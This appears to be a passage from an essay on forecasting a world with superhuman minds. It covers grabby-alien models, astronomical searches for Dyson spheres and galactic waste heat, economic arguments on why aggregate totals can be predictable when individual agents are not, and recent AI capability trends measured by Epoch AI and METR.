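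The 63 per cent is not far from Hanson and colleagues' 40 to 50 per cent, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both calculations assume that civilizations can expand across the universe and that nothing stops all of them from doing so. Hanson and colleagues also note that self-indication favours a high ratio of quiet civilizations to grabby ones, which makes it less likely that humanity will ever expand.

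### Whether a half-full universe is too much of a coincidence

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, give a reason to doubt any estimate that civilizations occupy close to half of the sites available to them, such as planets or regions of space. In their model, new civilizations appear at empty sites and existing ones die out until the two processes balance. If *r* is the birth rate divided by the death rate, the occupied share settles at *r*/(1 + *r*).

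This share is 0.1 per cent when *r* is a thousandth, and 99.9 per cent when *r* is a thousand. It is between 10 and 90 per cent only when *r* is between 1/9 and 9. If *r* could be anything from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the chance that it falls in that range is under 10 per cent. Kipping and Lewis conclude that the universe is probably either almost empty or almost full of technological life. Since it does not look full, they think people who expect to find aliens are relying on a fine-tuned value of *r*.

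Kipping and Lewis's formula does not apply directly to grabby civilizations, which never die out and so never reach a balance of births and deaths. They recognise that expansion could still be under way, but say this would raise a similar problem, because we would have to be living during a fairly rapid change.

They also suggest grabby aliens as a possible solution. These aliens could fill most of the universe while we live in a part that their expansion has not reached, since we could not have arisen anywhere else. They see some tension between this idea and the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere.

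Kipping later explained why the argument does not carry over easily to the expansion models. In the original version, a full universe is full of observers, so our failure to see any counts against it, but in the expansion models a full universe has almost no room for observers like us. The grabby-aliens model adds a reason to expect a partly full universe. The chance of a new civilization rises steeply with time, so few start while the universe is nearly empty, and none can start where it is already full. Most therefore start during the transition, when the universe is partly full.

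This reply is convincing if expanding civilizations are common enough for a transition to happen, but it does not rule out a universe where they are so rare that it stays nearly empty. The only arguments against such a universe rely on our apparent earliness or the self-indication assumption, so someone who rejects both has little reason to think a half-full universe is more likely than a nearly empty one.

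## Astronomical searches for expanding civilizations

The models of expansion assume that civilizations capture starlight, and anything that captures starlight gives off heat. Astronomers have looked for that heat around stars in our galaxy and from other galaxies as a whole, but have found none that only a civilization could explain.

### What captured starlight would look like

A Dyson sphere has to release the energy it takes from a star as waste heat, mostly as infrared radiation. If its collectors intercept a quarter of the star's light (a covering fraction of 25 per cent), the star looks 25 per cent dimmer in visible light, and the collectors emit the missing power as infrared. Astronomers searching for Dyson spheres assume that civilizations store or beam away only a negligible part of this energy.

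The temperature of the collectors determines which wavelengths to search. A warm object shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 2,900 micrometres divided by its temperature in kelvins. For the Sun's surface this is 0.5 micrometres, in visible light. For collectors it is about 10 micrometres at 300 kelvins, which is about room temperature, and about 100 micrometres at 30 kelvins.

Most searches use data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 micrometres. Astronomers can easily find stars and galaxies with extra infrared, but it is much harder to rule out dust as the cause, because dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared.

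### Seven candidates among five million stars

Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University, produced the best-known candidates. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues examined about five million stars within 1,000 light years. They looked for stars that were brighter than expected at 12 and 22 micrometres, then discarded those with an obvious natural explanation, such as young stars still surrounded by dust. The seven that remained, labelled A to G, are all M dwarfs, which are small, cool, red stars.

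Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars' masses, sizes and surface gravities are normal for M dwarfs, and that the stars whose spectra they took show no signs of youth. The two main natural explanations left were dust from colliding planets, in amounts that astronomers have hardly ever seen around M dwarfs, and a distant galaxy that happened to be behind the star.

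WISE could easily blend the light of a star with that of a galaxy behind it, because it blurred together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and about 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Some galaxies contain a black hole surrounded by so much hot dust that they are bright in the infrared but almost invisible otherwise.

The James Webb Space Telescope, which resolves much finer detail, observed candidates D and E in 2025. Another paper titled *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, July 2026) reported a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere at the estimated temperature of 180 kelvins would fit within about 0.01 arcseconds, so Webb could not have seen it separately from the star. The spectra also place both galaxies billions of light years away. At 15 micrometres, the star contributes only about 2 per cent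 of the light from candidate D and 10 per cent from candidate E.

For the other candidates, *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) used existing images to check whether the infrared came from each star's exact position. The table combines these results with the covering fractions that best fitted the original data.

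| Candidate | Distance in light years | Covering fraction if it were a Dyson sphere | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 8 per cent | A nearby radio source suggests a background galaxy |
| B | 690 | 7 per cent | Significant contamination, with a radio source at the same place |
| C | 720 | 14 per cent | Significant contamination, with another object 3.6 arcseconds away |
| D | 690 | 16 per cent | Webb found a background galaxy |
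| E | 900 | 8 per cent | Webb found a background galaxy |
| F | 860 | 17 per cent | Marginal signs of contamination |
| G | 820 | 13 per cent | Radio telescopes found a galaxy with an active black hole |

A and F are therefore the least settled candidates, but neither is promising. Ren and colleagues had found no obvious contamination at D in the older images, but Webb observations later revealed a galaxy there. The absence of obvious contamination in those images is therefore weak evidence that a candidate is real.

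Suazo and colleagues concluded that background galaxies could explain only a few of the candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in every million would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres, which gives two or three chance alignments. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been bright enough for WISE to detect only because a galaxy was behind them. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments. That figure is too high, because other steps in the search would have removed many of them, but it shows that seven alignments would not be surprising.

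A confirmed Dyson sphere 700 light years away would be poor evidence for rapid expansion through space. A rapidly expanding civilization that close would have had time to reach us unless it was very young, so the sphere's builders would more likely be capturing starlight without expanding. Searches for expanding civilizations therefore have to target other galaxies.

### How much a failed search rules out

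If a fraction *f* of galaxies contain swarms of collectors that a survey would certainly detect, the chance that *N* randomly chosen galaxies include none of them is (1 − *f*)^*N*, or approximately e^(−*fN*). This chance falls to 5 per cent when *fN* is about 3, so a survey of *N* galaxies that finds no swarms gives a 95 per cent upper limit on *f* of about 3/*N*.

With 1,000 galaxies, the upper limit is 0.3 per cent, though the true share of galaxies with swarms could be zero. *N* must count only the galaxies in which the survey would have detected a swarm. If it would have missed a swarm in half of the galaxies, the 1,000 galaxies count as 500 trials and the limit doubles to 0.6 per cent.

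### Searches of whole galaxies

Even settlers moving at a thousandth of the speed of light could cross a galaxy in about 100 million years, which is short compared with a galaxy's age. Astronomers therefore expect almost every galaxy to be either untouched or completely settled.

In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues searched for unusual infrared colours among about 100,000 WISE sources large enough to show up as more than points of light. However, dusty galaxies forming many stars have similar colours. *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the earlier search could set limits only on covering fractions of at least 50 to 80 per cent.

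Huang, Tao and Zhang set much stricter limits in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (January 2026). They calculated the maximum waste heat from collectors in each of 19,617 galaxies by assuming that collectors produced all the galaxy's light at 12 or 22 micrometres. For collectors at 300 kelvins, the typical maximum was 540 million times the Sun's output, or 1.8 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. Using the 3/*N* rule, they concluded that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies have collectors whose waste heat exceeds 21 per cent of a Milky Way-like galaxy's starlight.

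Curtis and colleagues make two criticisms of these limits. First, the 1.8 per cent is a fraction of the Milky Way's starlight instead of the galaxy's own, so it doesn't measure any galaxy's covering fraction. In a galaxy a tenth as bright, the same maximum would allow a covering fraction of 18 per cent. Second, Huang and colleagues left out galaxies whose colours suggested an active black hole or rapid star formation, but a galaxy full of collectors could have the same colours.

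Huang and colleagues accept that this filter would remove such a galaxy, but found that their limits hardly changed without it. However, for the 0.016 per cent limit, they chose as *N* only the roughly 18,600 galaxies whose maximum waste heat was below the 21 per cent threshold, so the search was certain to find none above it. The other 5 per cent of the sample, about 980 galaxies, are bright enough in the infrared to contain such a swarm. Dust probably explains the brightness of all of them, but this method cannot show that.

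In August 2026, Curtis and colleagues published a study of only 129 galaxies, but they modeled each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole together, using measurements at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. The ultraviolet and visible light shows how much starlight the dust is absorbing, and so how much infrared it should emit. They then tested whether adding a Dyson swarm to the model improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. It did not for any of the galaxies.

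To find out what they could have detected, they added the effects of simulated swarms at 300 kelvins to the data and repeated the analysis. In elliptical galaxies, which are mostly old and contain little dust, they detected half of the swarms at a covering fraction of only 4 to 5 per cent. In dustier spiral galaxies, detecting half required a covering fraction of about 20 per cent. The number of simulated swarms they detected gives the effective *N*.

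| Covering fraction | Swarms detected out of 129 | Upper limit on galaxies with such swarms | 3/*N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 19 | 14.6 per cent | 15.8 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 28 | 10.1 per cent | 10.7 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 112 | 2.6 per cent | 2.7 per cent |

The upper limits come from the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), which 3/*N* approximates well even for these small numbers. The limits are less strict than those of Huang and colleagues but much more trustworthy, because the simulations show what the search could detect. They still depend on the 129 galaxies being representative of galaxies in general, but the catalogue was meant to cover many types and was not a random sample.

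Dust around active black holes remained the main difficulty. For the galaxy M77, the data fitted either a very dusty black hole or a swarm capturing 18 per cent of the starlight. When Curtis and colleagues excluded the galaxy's centre, the estimate fell to 10 per cent, with an uncertainty range that included zero. This suggests the black hole explanation, since a civilization's waste heat should be spread out like the stars.

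### What the absence of detections refutes

A Dyson swarm shows up in these searches only if a civilization exists, spreads through its galaxy, captures a large share of the starlight and radiates the waste heat at a temperature the telescopes can detect. The searches therefore limit only the probability that all four conditions hold together.

Suppose that expanding civilizations occupy 10 per cent of galaxies, that they capture at least a quarter of the starlight in 40 per cent of those galaxies, and that half of the civilizations capturing that much radiate at a detectable temperature. Detectable swarms would then exist in 2 per cent of galaxies (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5), which is below the 2.6 per cent limit. If every expanding civilization captured that much starlight and radiated at about 300 kelvins, the limit would mean that they occupy fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies.

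A civilization could plausibly occupy a galaxy in several ways without capturing much of its light. Most of the light comes from a small number of very bright stars, while dim stars are far more numerous and last far longer. A civilization that wanted a lasting energy supply could enclose the dim stars, and so most of the stars in its galaxy, and still have a small covering fraction. It might also expand quietly, as Ivliev predicts, and capture almost no starlight. These searches can detect only energy capture about 20 orders of magnitude beyond humanity's, so humanity is no guide to what is normal at that scale.

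A civilization could also run its collectors cold, which would let it erase more bits with the same energy. The limits from Curtis and colleagues apply only above 100 kelvins. In 2016 the astronomer Brian Lacki looked for the extreme case, entire galaxies enclosed by screens only slightly warmer than the radiation that fills space, and found none among about three million. His search did not rule out galaxies that are only partly enclosed, or collectors at 50 kelvins. Searches for radio signals do not depend on the collectors' temperature. Lacki (2025), in *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, estimates that fewer than about one large galaxy in a million broadcasts radio on a galactic scale, though a civilization might have no reason to do so.

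Nearby galaxies are also a poor place to look for civilizations that expand quickly between galaxies. Half of the galaxies in the sample from Huang and colleagues are within about 280 million light years. If a galaxy at that distance looked full of collectors, a civilization expanding from it at half the speed of light would reach us within another 280 million years, and one expanding at 90 per cent within about 31 million. We could see such a galaxy only if we happened to live shortly before the civilization arrived. Finding none nearby would therefore not be surprising, even if civilizations already held half the universe.

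These searches are evidence against the idea that civilizations commonly fill their own galaxies with warm collectors, whether or not they spread to other galaxies. They are much weaker evidence about whether our descendants will expand, because advanced civilizations could be extremely rare and still expand whenever they arise.

### Why fast expansion is hard to see

Searches at greater distances would be a better test, but if civilizations expand quickly, there are few places outside a civilization's territory from which it can be seen. If *E* is the average number of visible civilizations in Olson's model, the chance that a perfect survey finds none is e^(−*E*). When civilizations fill half the universe, that chance is under 1 per cent if they expand at 0.5*c*, 77 per cent at 0.9*c* and 98 per cent at 0.99*c*, where *c* is the speed of light.

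Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, work out how a failed search should change our beliefs about expansion speed. They use the self-indication assumption, which favours slow expansion because slower expansion leaves more room for civilizations like ours to appear. To apply it, they divide the probability of each speed *v*, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, by *v*³.

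The effect is very large. Someone who thought that 10 and 90 per cent of light speed were equally likely would become 99.9 per cent confident in the slower speed, before looking at the sky at all. But if expansion is slow, the same reasoning implies that there should be many visible civilizations, so finding none is surprising. After a failed search, the divisor changes from *v*³ to

*v*³ + *s*(1 − *v*³)

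where *s* is the share of visible civilizations that the search would have detected. The table applies this to the same two speeds.

| Share of visible civilizations the search would detect | Probability of the slower speed after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 98.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 50 per cent |

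A perfect search that found nothing would exactly cancel the shift towards slow expansion. Nobody knows which row describes our situation, because Olson and Ord did not estimate how many visible civilizations existing surveys should have detected.

The self-indication assumption also lowers the estimated probability that a civilization like ours ever expands. If 10 per cent and 1 per cent seemed equally likely values beforehand, the assumption would make 1 per cent ten times as likely as 10 per cent. In this model, a failed search does not reverse that shift, and only starting to expand would. Olson and Ord argue that the pessimism applies to every independent obstacle that all civilizations face on the way to expansion, including the risk of extinction.

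### Whether the forecast can be tested

Hanson and colleagues' forecast of fast expansion is hard to refute by searching, because finding nothing is roughly what it predicts. Finding nothing also does little to confirm the forecast, because they already used the empty sky to estimate the speed of expansion, and counting the empty sky as a successful prediction would use the same evidence twice.

A positive result would be much more informative. If astronomers found several large territories, they could infer from the shapes how fast the territories were growing, and a low speed would refute the forecast. Curtis and colleagues plan to search roughly ten million galaxies that already have infrared measurements. Many of these will have data at fewer wavelengths, which makes swarms harder to detect. When the team repeated its tests using only measurements from large sky surveys, it could not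 reliably detect covering fractions below 15 per cent in any type of galaxy.

Engineers could test part of the reasoning, because Olson and Ord's calculation implies that the highest practical speed for a spacecraft is probably surprisingly low. They suggest watching projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims to send tiny probes to another star at 20 per cent of the speed of light. If much faster travel proved practical over very long distances, either the self-indication assumption or their model of expansion would probably be wrong, and their pessimism about human survival would lose its support.

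## Why totals can be predictable when individual agents are not

A life insurer with a million customers cannot say which customers will die next year, but it can accurately forecast the number of deaths. Many forecasts about the world after superhuman intelligence also concern totals, such as output, wages or the share of galaxies that civilizations hold. A total can be predictable without a model of each mind because independent differences cancel out, because constraints force a result whatever the agents intend, or because only some kinds of behaviour survive. Each mechanism depends on conditions that superhuman minds might not meet.

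### How differences cancel

If an insurer has a million customers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of dying, it should expect 10,000 deaths, give or take about 100. More generally, suppose a quantity varies independently for each of *N* agents, with the same mean and a standard deviation (typical spread) of σ. The average over all the agents then has a standard deviation of only σ/√*N*, which is 0.001σ for a million agents.

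An epidemic would ruin the insurer's forecast, because the customers' risks would rise together. The correlation *r* between two agents measures how far they vary together. It is 0 if one agent's deviation from the mean reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they always deviate by the same amount. If every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the average, which is its spread squared, is

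σ²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

The table applies this to a million agents.

| Correlation between each pair | Spread of the average | Number of independent agents with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001σ | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01σ | about 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.1σ | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.32σ | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.95σ | 1.1 |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes the average of a million agents about as uncertain as the average of ten independent ones. Adding more agents would barely reduce that uncertainty, because a larger *N* shrinks only the second term of the formula.

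Copies of one mind would be far more alike than that. If a billion ems belonged to 1,000 equal clans, with a correlation of 0.9 within clans and none between them, their average would have a spread of 0.03σ, about a thousand times as large as for a billion independent people. If the billion agents were instead copies of ten AI models, the spread would be 0.3σ, and with one model it would be 0.95σ. The number of different minds therefore matters much more than the size of the population. If developers trained their models on similar data, even the different minds would be correlated.

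Watching one copy does make the others easier to predict. If the correlation between copies were 0.9, someone who had watched one copy in a given situation could predict another with a spread of about 0.44σ instead of σ. But people living before superhuman intelligence can't use this method, because they have no copy to watch.

Forecasters also have no record of superhuman behaviour comparable to the insurer's record of past deaths. Averaging makes a total stable but does not reveal the mean around which the agents vary, so forecasters have to get the mean from somewhere else.

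### Shoppers who choose at random

Constraints can sometimes make totals predictable when individual choices are not. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker proved that demand for a good falls when its price rises, even if people choose at random among the things they can afford.

If shoppers each have $10 and spend a random share of it on bread and the rest on other things, the average number of loaves they buy is the average share times income, divided by price (Peck, 2006). Becker assumed that every share was equally likely, so the average share is one half. Shoppers then buy an average of 5 loaves when a loaf costs $1 and 2.5 when it costs $2.

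Individual shoppers remain unpredictable. One in four would by chance buy more bread at $2 a loaf than at $1. But a million independent shoppers would together buy about 5 million loaves at $1, give or take 3,000, and about 2.5 million at $2.

A budget limits only the most that someone can buy. A shopper with $10 who always buys four loaves will not react to the price until it passes $2.50. Total demand falls in Becker's example because the shoppers spread their choices over everything they can afford, and because the average share they spend on bread does not change with the price. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) therefore goes too far when it concludes from this example that it doesn't matter how people make decisions, because everything depends on institutional constraints such as budgets.

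An Econlib article adds that the argument works only for constraints that directly change what people can choose. It also cites the economist Israel Kirzner's 1962 objection that although Becker's shoppers take prices as given, not everyone in a market can, because somebody has to set the prices deliberately.

The proof also shows that a correct forecast of a total may reveal little about the minds behind it. Becker pointed out, in a passage quoted by Fresh Economic Thinking, that demand that falls as prices rise is equally good evidence for rational and irrational households. *Of Microfoundations* further concludes that economists cannot infer people's welfare from prices and quantities unless they know that choices reflect preferences. Someone could therefore forecast what a population of superhuman minds would consume without learning what they valued.

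### Markets of random traders

Becker thought that markets could be "quite rational" even if households were not. But Sundstrom (2014) cautions that a market does not necessarily allocate goods efficiently just because people buy less when prices rise. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder studied efficiency directly.

*The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes how the work began with a course Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University. Six buyers and six sellers, mostly business students, traded an unnamed good by computer. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon settled near that range. The students then wrote programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common, but their prices also settled near that range, though they fluctuated more.

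Gode and Sunder then filled the market with twelve copies of their own one-line program. Each seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and the good's value to it. The programs had no memory and learned nothing, yet prices again came close to the predicted range.

Economists measure a market's efficiency by dividing the traders' total gain by the largest total gain possible. The students and the random programs both reached about 99 per cent. Gode and Sunder spent months checking their software for mistakes, but none of the bugs they found changed the result. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) reports that forbidding trades at a loss was enough to raise efficiency "close to 100 percent". When the programs could trade at a loss, efficiency was low and prices never settled.

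Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example that helps explain this. Five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The total gain is largest, at 15, when only the three buyers with the highest values and the three sellers with the lowest costs trade. If all ten people trade, the total gain is only 5, because the values add up to 30 and the costs to 25.

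That bad result is still possible when losses are banned, because each buyer could trade with the seller whose cost is one less than the buyer's value. But the rules of the auction make it unlikely. Only the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell count at any moment, and buyers who value the good more tend to bid more, even when they bid at random. A buyer who picks a random price up to 10 has a 90 per cent chance of outbidding one who picks a random price up to 2. In a simple model with one worthwhile trade and an unlimited number of traders who ought not to trade, Sunder found that expected efficiency never fell below about 80 per cent.

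Gode and Sunder regarded the ban on losses as part of the market's discipline. Tubaro disagrees, because a market can stop people from spending money they don't have, but only the buyer knows what a good is worth to that buyer. Refusing a bad trade therefore takes some rationality. The design also made traders buy their most valuable unit first, or sell their cheapest first, which is another sensible habit. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the experiment and found that the results depend crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules.

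The 99 per cent figure is therefore strong evidence that some markets can work well without clever traders. It is much weaker evidence about markets with very clever traders, who might deceive one another or change the rules, which the random programs could not do.

### Survival without intention

Competition can also make a result predictable by removing the agents that would have produced a different one. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that businesses survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended.

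Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, although no traveller chose it for that reason. If the petrol moved to another road, the traffic would move too, without any driver changing route. The economist can predict where the surviving travellers will be as a group, but not what will happen to a particular traveller.

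The forecast that colonists will use all their resources for speed has this form. So does Finney and colleagues' example of butterflies that avoid people without understanding them.

Alchian also warned against mistaking luck for skill. In an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A business that has lasted a century may likewise have no special ability, if enough others started alongside it.

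Market selection does not always keep the agents an economist would expect. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews several reasons for this. Selection can only act on kinds of behaviour that already exist, and the policy with the highest expected profit may not be the one most likely to survive. In a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, for example, firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends pay out so much that a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts them.

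Inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because which firms are most profitable depends on prices, and prices change as some firms grow and others shrink. Something similar can happen to investors. When people are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible event, those with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth. But when some of those trades are unavailable, over-optimistic investors may push up an asset's price so far that it is best for rational investors to save less and spend more, even though they then lose their share of the wealth.

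Patience itself is easier to forecast. If two investors earn the same return and one spends an extra 1 per cent of her wealth each year, after 500 years she will have 0.7 per cent as much as the other. A forecaster could expect patient agents to own most of a competitive economy eventually, without knowing what they were saving for. The forecast would still depend on property rights lasting that long.

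### One agent, or several that agree

The formula for averages gives every agent equal weight. If independent agents control different shares of the world's resources, the spread of the total is σ√(Σ*s*²), where *s* is each agent's share. When one agent controls half and a million others divide the rest equally, the spread is about 0.5σ, because the million add almost no uncertainty but don't reduce the uncertainty from the large agent. If a singleton controls everything, the spread is σ, and forecasting the total means forecasting the singleton.

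Selection would not help with prediction either, since a singleton has no rivals. It might let its parts compete, but under rules it chose. Sunder notes that when an authority allocates goods by order instead of through a market, efficiency can be arbitrarily low, or even negative.

Physical constraints would still apply to a singleton, but they would predict less about it than about a crowd. A single shopper who chooses at random has a 25 per cent chance of buying more bread after the price doubles. Similarly, a singleton might do more computing after the energy needed for each operation doubled, by giving up some other use of energy. Physics would limit how much computing it could do, but the amount it did within that limit would depend on what it wanted.

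Several agents could have a similar effect by agreeing not to compete. In Tubaro's example market, competition leads to three sales at a price between 5 and 6. If the five sellers agreed on the single price that maximized their joint profit, they would charge just under 8 and sell two units. The table compares this outcome with a competitive price of 5.5.

| | Competition | Agreement among sellers |
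|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 15 | 14 |
| Sellers' gain | 7.5 | about 12 |
| Buyers' gain | 7.5 | about 2 |

An earlier forecast of the total gain would be nearly right, but one of the price or the buyers' share would be badly wrong. Agreements like this are hard to keep, because the seller whose cost is 5 now sells nothing and could make a secret deal with the buyer who would pay 6. Copies of one mind might keep them more easily, since each copy could predict fairly well what the others would do. Forecasts of subsistence wages among ems assume that such agreements fail.

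### When agents change their rules

Even a regularity that has held for decades can disappear when circumstances change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past statistics are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change how they make decisions once they understand the policy. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

Inflation and unemployment are the usual example of a pattern in totals that fails when people's expectations change. Suppose that unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of inflation above that. If people expect 2 per cent, a government that raises inflation to 6 per cent cuts unemployment to 3 per cent. A statistician would see a reliable trade-off in the data. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent while inflation stays at 6.

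Superhuman minds would presumably notice such patterns sooner than people do, and change their behaviour sooner when doing so benefited them. The critique is therefore a serious problem for forecasts that extend human habits to other minds, such as Hanson's expectation that ems will tend to marry. It also applies to his sequence of growth modes, because he does not identify what causes each one and so cannot say whether the cause will persist.

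Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that a policy does not change, mainly people's preferences and the available technology. A forecaster knows neither for superintelligences. But energy limits do not depend on anyone's decision rules, and Becker's result holds for many such rules, as long as the average share that people spend on each good stays about the same. Forecasts that rest on constraints are therefore less vulnerable to the critique than forecasts that rest on observed habits. The critique also shows only that a regularity *can* shift, not by how much, and sometimes it shifts very little.

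### Rational people and disorderly totals

Greater rationality would not necessarily make superintelligences easier to forecast as a group. In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that individual rationality guarantees very little about totals.

Their results concern excess demand, which is the amount people want to buy at given prices minus the amount they want to sell. Even if everyone is perfectly rational, excess demand can vary with prices in almost any way, at least when no price is close to zero. Rationality alone requires only that excess demand changes without sudden jumps, that it stays the same if all prices double, and that the total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell.

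Becker's shoppers behave in a more orderly way because their incomes are fixed. In most economies, people earn their incomes by selling things, so a change in prices also makes some richer and others poorer. Suppose each worker wants to earn exactly $200 a day. At $20 an hour they work ten hours, and at $25 they work eight, so a higher wage reduces the supply of labour. If employers want 18 − 0.4*w* hours a day from each worker at an hourly wage of *w* dollars, they also want ten hours at $20 and eight at $25. Supply equals demand at both wages, so someone who knew exactly what every worker and employer wanted still could not tell which wage would prevail.

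Tubaro observes that, taken together with Gode and Sunder's experiment, these results suggest that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for orderly totals.

The usual reply is that disorder may still be rare, because the three economists showed only what is possible when a theorist may choose any preferences and any distribution of property. In 1983 Werner Hildenbrand proved that total demand for a good falls as its price rises if people with the same income behave alike on average and each higher level of income has fewer people than the one below. The result is useful for a large and varied population, but it takes incomes as given, so it does not determine which of the two wages would prevail.

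If workers could be copied cheaply, wages would fall to the cost of running a worker, regardless of how many hours each worker preferred to work. In this case, the cost constraint makes the forecast possible, and assuming that the workers are rational adds little.

### Two measures of AI progress

Recent AI development is a test of how far to trust aggregate trends. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reported in September 2026 for the previous two years.

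METR instead estimates the length of tasks that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024.

The two trends, one apparently steady and the other faster, conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI also found that its index sped up in 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to 15. If task length doubled every 196 days at the slower rate and every 89 days at the faster one, each doubling would correspond to 4.3 and 3.7 points respectively. The comparison is rough, because METR's longer period includes the recent fast years, but a steady rise on the index is about what one would expect if task length were doubling at a steady, faster rate.

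The index is a good example of a predictable total. It has grown steadily partly because the quirks of its many tests partly cancel out. It also tracks the best model from any company, so one company's disappointing release has little effect, and forecasters could extend the trend without knowing which company would lead. But the leading developers rely on similar chips and methods, so a chip shortage or a joint decision to slow down would affect them all at once. We can learn little about such events from two years of steady growth.

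METR's figures show how much a change in growth rate can alter a forecast. Over two years, task length grows 13-fold if it doubles every 196 days, the long-run trend, and nearly 300-fold if it doubles every 89 days. If the faster estimate is right, a forecast that extended the long-run trend from the start of 2024 would have been too low by a factor of more than 20 after two years.

That estimate is uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Several later estimates of the doubling time are around four months. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend could change again without anyone being able to measure it.

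People directed most of the research behind both trends. If AI systems take over that work, the decisions that produced the trends will change, which is the situation Lucas warned about.
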